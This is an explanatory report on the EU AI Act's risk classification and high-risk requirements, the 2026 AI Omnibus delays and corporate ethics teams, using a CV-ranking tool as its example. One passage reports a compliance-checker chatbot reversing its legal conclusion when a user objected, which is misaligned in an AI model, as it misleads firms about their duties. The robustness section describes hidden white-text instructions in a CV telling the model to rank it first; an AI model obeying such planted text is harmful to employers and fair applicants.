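# The EU AI Act and Corporate AI Ethics Teams: How They Work and Whether They Make AI Safer and Fairer

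## What the AI Act and corporate ethics teams are

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and places duties on the companies and public bodies that build or use AI, with heavier duties where the AI could do more harm. A company that breaches the Act can be fined or ordered to take its product off the market. A corporate AI ethics team, which many companies call a responsible AI team, consists of employees whose job is to find and reduce the harms of their company's AI products. The team often works on products that nobody outside the company has seen yet, and it has as much authority as management gives it.

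Suppose a software firm builds a program that compares CVs with a job description and ranks the applicants for recruiters. A supermarket chain buys it to fill several thousand jobs a year. Before launch, the software firm's ethics team might test the program on pairs of CVs that are identical except for the first name, to see whether Maria ranks below Martin. If she does, the team might ask the engineers to remove a data source, or ask management to delay the launch.

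The AI Act covers the same tool because its list of sensitive uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Annex III*, includes AI for recruiting people and filtering their applications. This makes the tool a high-risk system, which must meet the Act's full set of product requirements. Guidance on the European Commission's *Employment* page treats ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. The software firm will have to test and document the tool before selling it, and the supermarket chain will have its own duties when using it. These duties do not apply before December 2027.

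Amazon built a tool of this kind in the 2010s. Its engineers trained it on past applications to the company, most of which came from men, and the tool learned to favour men for technical jobs. People inside the company found the problem, though no AI law required Amazon to look for it, and Amazon dropped the project.

### What "safe" and "equitable" mean

"Safe" here means more than free from injury. The stated aim of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and non-discrimination. A ranking tool is unlikely to injure anyone, but it can do harm in the Act's sense if it excludes people from jobs because of their age or a disability.

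"Equitable" means that a product produces no unjustified differences between groups. A difference alone is weak evidence of unfairness. If a warehouse job involves driving a forklift, a tool that favours applicants with a forklift licence may shortlist fewer women and still be fair, because the job requires the licence. If the tool marks people down for a two-year gap in their CV, it will disadvantage mothers most, and that difference is unjustified unless such gaps predict poor work. Much of the practical difficulty is in telling these cases apart, which requires knowledge of the job that a statute or test suite alone doesn't provide.

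### A law built like a product-safety law

The AI Act extends to AI the kind of law the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces this approach to a Council resolution of 1985, under which legislators would write general safety requirements into law and leave the technical detail to standards. In 2008 the EU overhauled the system and named it the New Legislative Framework. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the overhaul strengthened checks before sale by independent organisations called notified bodies, and checks after sale by public authorities.

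The Act sets general requirements that the ranking tool must meet, for instance that its training data be sufficiently representative. European standards organisations then write harmonised standards, technical documents that turn these requirements into things an engineer can measure. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does so is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the requirements, puts the CE mark on it, and may sell it anywhere in the EU. Once it is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect it and have it corrected or withdrawn if it falls short. Their general powers come from a 2019 regulation on products of all sorts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act applies that whole regulation to AI systems by extending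 each mention of a "product" to include them.

A manufacturer can usually put a CE mark on a product without a government office approving it, because this kind of law makes the manufacturer responsible for the assessment. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) contrasts this with medicines, which a public authority must approve before they are sold. Some products do require a notified body to take part, but among the stand-alone uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can currently require one. The firm that sells the ranking tool will therefore assess the tool itself. Much depends on who does that work inside the firm and whether anyone listens to them, which is one reason to study the law and the ethics teams together.

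Product safety law fits AI imperfectly. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An engineer can estimate both for a lift cable, but it is much harder to say how severe the harm is when a hiring system shortlists applicants over fifty slightly less often than younger people with the same record. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the law as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two.

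The Act also has a commercial purpose. It guarantees free movement of AI products across the EU and stops member states from adding their own restrictions unless the Act allows them. An early motive for legislating was to keep the market from splitting, because some countries had begun to consider national rules.

### Systems and models, providers and deployers

Two distinctions determine who has which obligations under the Act. The first is between an AI system and an AI model. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's copy, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that doesn't infer is outside the definition. A program that has learned from past hiring which CVs look promising is therefore an AI system, but a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, following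 a rule that a person wrote, is not.

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that contain them. The ranking tool might run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which the software firm rents from another company. That model can also write poems and summarise contracts, so it counts as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The system is the whole tool, including the model, the instructions given to it, the CV reader and the screen that recruiters use.

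The Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. In the example, the software firm is the provider of the tool, the supermarket chain is the deployer, and the company behind the language model is the provider of the model. A company can be both, as the supermarket chain would be if it commissioned its own ranking tool and used it under its own name. The applicants are neither, although the tool affects them most.

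Each of these companies may have an ethics team, and each team has different information. Staff at the model company can test the model's general tendencies but do not know that someone will use it to hire cashiers. Staff at the software firm know the purpose, but only the supermarket chain can see whom it hires.

### How companies came to employ ethics teams

Corporate ethics teams are newer than product-safety law. Around 2016, several public failures made software bias a problem for company managers. In March, Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of release, after users had led it to post racist messages. In May, the news organisation ProPublica reported that a score US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The score's maker disputed the analysis. In September, Amazon, Facebook, Google,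 DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to develop good practice.

Companies then published principles. Google issued a set in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Public bodies wrote principles too. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. But the AI Act's preamble says the rules for high-risk systems should take into account the ethics guidelines of an EU expert group.

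Companies need people to apply their AI principles to products, so they began to pay staff to do it. Microsoft set up an internal advisory committee on AI ethics in 2017 and an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Google had a research team on ethical AI by 2018. Some of these employees study bias, while others write internal rules or take part in the release review, the procedure for deciding whether a product may launch and on what conditions. Management can undo these teams, rules or principles on its own, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped the pledge in its 2018 principles not to build AI for weapons.

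### When the rules apply

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, Parliament and the Council informally agreed on it on 9 December 2023 and signed it on 13 June 2024. Its provisions take effect at different times. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, moved some of the dates and added new bans. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new deadlines, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms the start of enforcement in August.

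| Date | What starts to apply | Date in the 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans on particular AI practices | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules, for example for chatbots and deepfakes | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None |
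| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the ranking tool | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

So in December 2026, a firm can sell a ranking tool in the EU without meeting any of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Act leaves existing EU rules on data protection, employment and discrimination intact, and a rejected applicant keeps whatever remedies those rules provide.

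### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The EU postponed these rules because standards and guidance were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, according to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Legislators were also short of time, so they separated the AI amendments from a larger digital package and fast-tracked them, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

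Supporters of the delay argue that it would reduce costs and legal uncertainty. Under the original timetable, providers would have had to show that their data were representative enough without an agreed method of measuring this. The European Commission warned in its proposal for the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) that keeping the original timetable would significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation. It estimated that the whole package of simplifications, including the delay, would save roughly €297 million to €433 million. It also maintained that the package would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it altered neither the range of regulated systems nor the substance of the requirements.

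Opponents saw the delay as a loss of protection, and European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society organisations, attacked the wider digital package as a rollback of rights. Job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for protections that legislators had judged necessary, because providers of ranking tools need not meet the requirements until then. The missing standards did not make compliance impossible, since standards are voluntary and companies had been able to read the requirements since July 2024. The shortage of notified bodies mattered even less for ranking tools, because their providers assess them without one. The Commission produced no impact assessment for the proposal, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

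The sixteen-month delay may have a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The AI Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one copy, it can keep selling others of the same design. A firm that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk rules, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030, but private employers' systems have no end date. How much this matters depends on how often providers redesign their tools and on what authorities count as a "significant" change. AI products change quickly, so many may lose the exemption early, but providers still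 have a reason to launch before the deadline and keep later changes small.

Supporters of the delay have a good case that the rules would have started badly without standards or functioning authorities. Their claim that protection stays the same is weaker, because applicants ranked by an exempt tool in 2028 will have less protection even though the wording of the requirements is unchanged. Parliament and Council limited the delay by setting fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the start of the rules to depend on the availability of standards or other support tools. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply anyway unless the EU passes another law to postpone them.

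## How the Act sorts AI systems by risk

The postponed high-risk rules will apply to only some of the AI on sale in Europe. To find out what the Act requires of a product, its provider first checks whether Article 5 bans the practice. If not, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk, either because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. If the system is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, the provider also checks whether an exemption applies. Finally, it checks whether Article 50 requires anyone to tell people that AI is involved. None of these rules covers an email spam filter, so its provider has no specific product duties under the Act.

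A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* lists intended purpose near the top, just after whether the software is an AI system at all. A general writing assistant does not count as a recruitment tool merely because a recruiter could use it as one, but it does if the provider advertises it as a way to sort applicants. A customer that turns a general product into a recruitment tool on its own initiative takes over the provider's duties.

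| Product | What decides its class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking tool | Annex III lists recruitment, and the tool profiles people | High-risk |
| Tool that only reformats CVs | The work is preparatory | Not high-risk |
| Customer-service chatbot | It talks to people but has no listed use | Transparency duties only |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | It is a medical device that needs an independent check | High-risk |

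### Banned practices

The bans that have applied since February 2025 include AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, and AI that builds face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. Most of the bans have conditions. For example, a supermarket chain may not use software that reads its cashiers' moods from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5 does not forbid using the same software on customers, but that use is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Data protection law may still prohibit it.

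### High-risk through a regulated product

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be either a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an independent assessment of the product before sale.

Software that looks for tumours in CT scans meets both conditions. It is itself a medical device because its purpose is diagnosis, and EU medical device law requires a notified body to check nearly all diagnostic software. A program that books scanner appointments is not a medical device, so this route does not apply to it.

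Components are harder to classify. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, excludes components that serve only purposes such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. AI that arranges images on a radiologist's screen would therefore be excluded if a fault would only waste time, but not if it could mix up two patients' scans.

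The AI Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) calls this one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that machinery makers would otherwise have to follow two overlapping sets of safety rules. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

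### High-risk through a listed use

A stand-alone system is high-risk under Article 6(2) if its intended purpose is one of the uses listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Other uses in these areas are not high-risk under Article 6(2).

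Small differences in use can change a system's risk category. Software that rates a person's creditworthiness is high-risk, but software that rates only companies is not. If an accounting firm uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering, the high-risk entries for law enforcement do not cover that software. They could cover it if the police delegated an investigation to the firm.

The ranking tool is clearly high-risk because the European Commission reads "evaluate candidates" as covering any assessment of suitability that appreciably influences hiring. The provider cannot avoid this classification by splitting the tool into modules, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. It applies the same rule to groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out linked actions with some independence.

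### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software in the listed areas does little more than clerical work. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out in full, exempts a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the language of a report.
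- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

These conditions describe work that should not materially influence a decision. The European Commission's examples of preparatory work on job applications include converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories. The CV-reformatting tool can use the exemption if it does only this kind of work. If it labels some CVs as more useful than others, it is evaluating applicants and becomes high-risk. It also loses the exemption if it is a working part of the ranking tool.

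A tool that uses a language model to reformat CVs needs closer scrutiny because it may drop a qualification or make a job sound less senior. The Commission suggests that software that only displays facts, such as an unaltered employment history, may not be on the high-risk list at all. A provider whose tool is off the list has nothing to file, but one that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the tool in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this registration, but Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form.

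A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. The exemption is for tools that leave the judgement to someone else, and profiling is itself a judgement about a person. The ranking tool profiles applicants when it predicts how well they would do the job, so its provider cannot claim the exemption by calling the scores "preparatory". Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any conclusion about them.

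A hiring tool can also be high-risk because it profiles someone other than the applicant. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' decisions might meet one of the four conditions. In the Commission's example, though, the tool also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, which makes it high-risk.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and they have a commercial reason to decide that it does. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the written assessment, order a provider to meet the high-risk requirements, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. The register at least lets authorities and customers find the systems providers have exempted.

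### Transparency duties

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply alongside the rules for the other classes, so a high-risk system can be subject to both. A supermarket chatbot that answers questions about refunds and opening hours is not among the listed high-risk uses, but its provider must design it so that shoppers know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. The provider must also mark the chatbot's text in a form that software can detect. Deployers who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the material is artificial.

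Most of these duties have applied since August 2026. Providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If the supermarket chain later uses its chatbot to interview job applicants and score their answers, the chatbot becomes a recruitment tool and moves into the high-risk class.

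### A definition of risk and a list of uses

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but a provider doesn't estimate either to classify a system. Legislators judged risk in general when they wrote the list, and the provider of a high-risk system will assess its particular risks later, as part of the product requirements. The exemption refers to a "significant risk of harm", but it doesn't require a separate estimate either. In the European Commission's reading, meeting one of the four conditions is enough, even if some risk remains.

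Such a list can include harmless uses. A café owner who uses AI to rank ten applicants a year is using a high-risk system, just like a supermarket chain that could wrongly exclude thousands. The exemption does not help the café owner, because it depends on what the tool does, regardless of how many people it affects.

The high-risk list can also miss serious harms. It covers AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals but not AI that prices car insurance, even though a biased model could make driving to work unaffordable for some groups. It also omits companion apps that lonely teenagers come to depend on. Unless such an app's methods are manipulative enough to be banned, its provider may only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

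The main argument for a list is that firms can know their duties before they launch a product. If the Act instead covered every system that posed a significant risk, a firm might wait years for a court to decide whether its product was included. Firms that wanted to avoid the rules could also more easily argue that their own products were safe.

Defenders of the list also point out that the Commission can add uses to it through a delegated act, a quicker procedure in which Parliament and Council can object but do not negotiate the text. A new use must belong to one of the list's eight areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. Car insurance could plausibly qualify as an essential service. The companion app fits none of the areas well, so covering it would probably take a new law, as any new ban does.

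### Grok and the ban on sexualised images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Act did not list image generation as a high-risk use, and none of the bans then in Article 5 named this practice. The duties to label artificial images did not yet apply, and labels would have done little to help the people shown.

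On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. Because this requirement is general, the Commission could apply it to a harm that legislators had not listed. But it covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not apply to a small app made for undressing people in photographs.

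Legislators then extended the list of bans by adding new ones to the AI Omnibus, an amending law already under negotiation. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Eleven months is fast for EU legislation; the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. The change would probably have taken longer if the Omnibus had not already been in progress.

The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, a provider may not sell a system intended for this. A provider of a general image generator also breaks the law if two things are true:

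- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and correcting misuse that people report.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who does so privately is not a deployer under the Act, so punishing them is a matter for criminal law.

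The ban on images made without consent would not have covered everything Grok produced. It applies to images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude images where the intimate parts are covered. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis. The AI Act does not ban a tool that makes only such pictures of adults, although national laws on privacy and image rights may give the women a remedy.

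The safeguards test is more adaptable than a list. A court can ask what misuse was foreseeable and which precautions were reasonable, even for a kind of product that did not exist in 2026. But the test gives providers less certainty than a list would, because the meaning of "reasonable and adequate" will change as filters improve and users find new ways around them.

### How well firms can classify their own systems

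The case for a list of high-risk uses depends on whether firms can tell if their systems are on it. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, applied the draft Act to 106 AI systems for use in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. So the high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The sample was not representative of the market. The share of unclear cases may be smaller now, because the institute did not have the final law or the later guidelines.

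More recent evidence suggests that the difficulty of classifying systems is concentrated in certain products. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five judged a CV-ranking tool to be high-risk. The other system marks out structures in medical scans and also predicts characteristics of the patient's body, so it may count as sorting people by biometric data. Three experts called it high-risk, which would make it lawful; one thought it was prohibited, and one could not tell. The panel was only five academics, and the researchers had chosen the second system because its class was open to dispute.

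Small firms without a lawyer may turn to a compliance checker, an online tool that takes details about a system and reports which rules apply. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were public, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers wrote six test scenarios, ranging from emotion recognition at work to a spam filter, entered them into the eight checkers that used questionnaires, and compared the 48 resulting reports for content and clarity.

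The checkers covered classification best. Ten of the twelve dealt with the bans and with high-risk status, but only four or five dealt with each of the main requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and human oversight. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that established whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which a firm must know to identify its duties. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may" or "likely". Some of this is proper legal caution, but the reports often didn't specify which missing fact would have settled the question.

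Some checkers also assigned the wrong risk class. One treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban covers only its use for law enforcement in public places. A chatbot-based checker wrongly classed a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classed it as high-risk when running on the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, the same checker changed its conclusion after the user objected, so a firm might be able to push it toward a lenient answer. None of the twelve checkers visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent.

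Tao and colleagues did not work out the correct legal answer for every report, so their study gives no overall error rate. It does show that a firm should not treat a checker's report as proof of its system's risk class. A firm might drop a lawful product that was wrongly labeled "prohibited", and an incorrect "low-risk" label would leave the people the system ranks or scores without the protections the Act intends for them.

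The European Commission's guidelines could settle many of the disputed cases, but they are late. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, and the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. In September the Commission still described them as a draft on its website.

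The worked examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are the most useful part for a firm unsure whether its system is high-risk. In one of them, a tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is exempt, but a tool that decides which qualifications the job needs is high-risk, because it helps determine who can get the job. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. If the final version appears on schedule, providers of stand-alone systems will have about eleven months to use it before the high-risk rules apply.

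## What a high-risk system must meet before and after sale

The applicant-ranking tool is on the Act's high-risk list and cannot use the exemption for minor tasks, so its provider will have to meet the full set of product requirements. For AI used in employment, these requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. The AI Omnibus postponed Articles 6 to 27, which contain the classification rules, the product requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reports, but those have no effect yet because they cover only high-risk systems, and no system is classified as high-risk until Article 6 applies.

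The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments changed the dates far more than the requirements. A firm designing a ranking tool today can therefore see most of the requirements it will have to meet.

### Designing and testing the tool

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider lists the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, estimates them, takes measures against them, and revises the list when data from real use come in. For the ranking tool, the risks might include that the software misreads two-column CVs, that it marks candidates down for career gaps, and that recruiters look only at the top twenty names. The article covers only risks that design or technical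 information could reasonably reduce, which excludes a general loss of recruiters' jobs.

The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For example, if engineers could fix a tool that misreads two-column CVs, the provider cannot just mention the fault in the manual.

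The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The sentence in the Act doesn't specify who decides this, so the provider makes the first judgement.

Article 9 also requires tests before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has set in advance, which stops a firm from looking at the results and then deciding that they were good enough. The Act gives no sample sizes, although the size of the test matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the tool misreads 2% of two-column CVs. A test on 50 such CVs would find no errors about 36% of the time (0.98 to the power of 50), while a test on 300 would miss the problem less than once in 400 attempts.

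Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the tool. The provider must examine the data for biases and gaps, and write down its assumptions about what they measure. For example, a firm that treats past hiring records as evidence of who did the job well is making an assumption that may be false, because those records show whom managers chose.

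Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life. Robustness means that the tool keeps working when something goes wrong or the input is unusual. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI. For example, an applicant might put white text on a white background in a CV, telling the language model to rank it first. If the tool goes on learning after sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which employers hire the people the tool recommends and those hires are fed back into it as evidence that its recommendations were right. A high-risk system that meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, without a second check. The AI Omnibus only repeats this rule in the AI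 Act to make it easier to find.

### The documents behind the tool

The provider must record all this work in technical documentation, which Article 11 requires it to draw up before sale and keep up to date. The documentation must describe how the tool works, how the provider built and tested it, and which risks the provider found, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the tool complies. The provider must keep it for ten years after the tool goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the AI Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms slightly too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

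Current documentation practices fall some way short of these requirements. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues built software that uses a product's documentation to identify its requirements under the Act. For an open-source CV-ranking tool, it generated 126 separate requirements under 24 articles. It also looked for 44 facts that help decide the risk class, such as the tool's field of use and degree of autonomy, but could not determine 38 of them from the documentation. The developers had no duty to write such documentation, and some of the facts may not have been relevant to the tool, so the 38 unknowns indicate a starting point for compliance rather than a breach of the Act.

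Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically. The logs must make it possible to spot risky situations, follow the product after sale and monitor its use, but the Act specifies their contents only for certain biometric systems. A useful log for the ranking tool would contain the job description, the model version, each applicant's score and whether the recruiter departed from it. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. A firm that deletes its logs after six months may have no record to check if an applicant complains later.

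The supermarket chain will see little of the technical file, but it gets the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. These must cover the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it performs worse, the measures for human oversight and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. As the deployer, the chain is legally required to follow them.

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, incident reports and contact with authorities. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out what management and other staff are responsible for. The firm must therefore assign each of these responsibilities to someone in writing, though the Act does not require an ethics team. The effort may be proportionate to the firm's size, and the AI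 Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies simplify parts of the system.

### How much of this concerns AI

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) examines how many of these duties are specific to AI and how many could apply to other products. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and Siemens, used the Act's numbering and modal verbs to split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations. They removed permissions, duties of the Commission and sentences that only introduce others, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified each obligation by whether it addresses a source of risk specific to AI, prescribes a process, or demands a document. A majority vote, weighted by the raters' confidence, decided the class.

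| Article | Obligations | AI-specific | Process | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, instructions | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

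Two researchers used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 AI-specific sources of risk. Seventeen concern data and traceability, such as wrong labels; thirteen concern how people and AI work together; and ten are technical, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Schnitzer and colleagues found no explicit mention of distribution shift, which occurs when the world changes and no longer matches the data a model learned from. It could affect a ranking tool trained before supermarkets introduced self-checkouts.

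The 31% is based on a count of clauses and indicates how much the Act leaves the provider to find for itself. It does not measure how much of the law is useful. Article 9, for example, scored zero, yet it requires the provider to look for every foreseeable risk, including distribution shift.

The classification also involved judgement. The raters all worked at the same institution, and they agreed least about the AI-specific class, where one pair had a kappa of only 0.46 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). The study used the Act's text from before the July amendments. Three of its 40 risk sources, all about leaks and misuse of sensitive data, came from Article 10(5). The AI Omnibus deleted that provision but moved its conditions to a new Article 4a.

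### Turning "appropriate" into a test

An engineer cannot test for "appropriate" accuracy without knowing what to measure, on which CVs, and how good the result has to be. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply most of these details. A standard on accuracy could explain how to choose a metric for a ranking, draw the test sample and report the uncertainty. A standard on risk management could require the firm to set its criteria for acceptable risk before seeing any results, as the established standard for medical devices does.

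A standard for all high-risk systems is unlikely to set a pass mark, because it has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and no single error rate suits all three. Statisticians also have no special authority to decide how many good applicants a ranking tool may wrongly push down the list, since that is a question of values. The standard will probably require the provider to choose a number, justify it and keep to it. That would still improve on the word "appropriate" alone, because an inspector could check whether the provider had done so.

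The standards are late. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. Parliament and Council had not yet agreed on the law then, so the drafters had to work from a text that was still changing. The international standards they could borrow from mostly deal with how an organisation manages AI, whereas the Act needs standards for judging whether a particular product is safe for the people it affects. Many national delegations also have to agree on the drafts. In October 2025, the two bodies let their AI committee skip the final vote on delayed drafts, hoping to have the main ones ready by the end of 2026.

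That same month a draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first of the set released for public comment. In May 2026, according to Schnitzer and colleagues, the standards were still in progress and at risk of further delay. In July the preamble of the AI Omnibus still described them as delayed. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, dates from 2023, and companies already advertise certificates for it. It is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate creates no legal presumption that a ranking tool complies. Even a finished European standard creates that presumption only once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal.

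Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications that have the same legal effect as standards. It can do this where standards are overdue or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and none is likely to appear within a reasonable time. In the meantime, CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies to map their uses of AI and follow the drafts.

### Who checks the tool before sale

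Once the tests are done and the file is complete, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. Article 43 sets the procedure, which depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Ranking tool and all other listed uses outside biometrics | The provider alone |
| Listed biometric system whose provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
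| Listed biometric system whose provider did not, or could not | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

The ranking tool's provider follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation. A notified body would make similar checks from outside the company. It may not also sell consultancy. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years.

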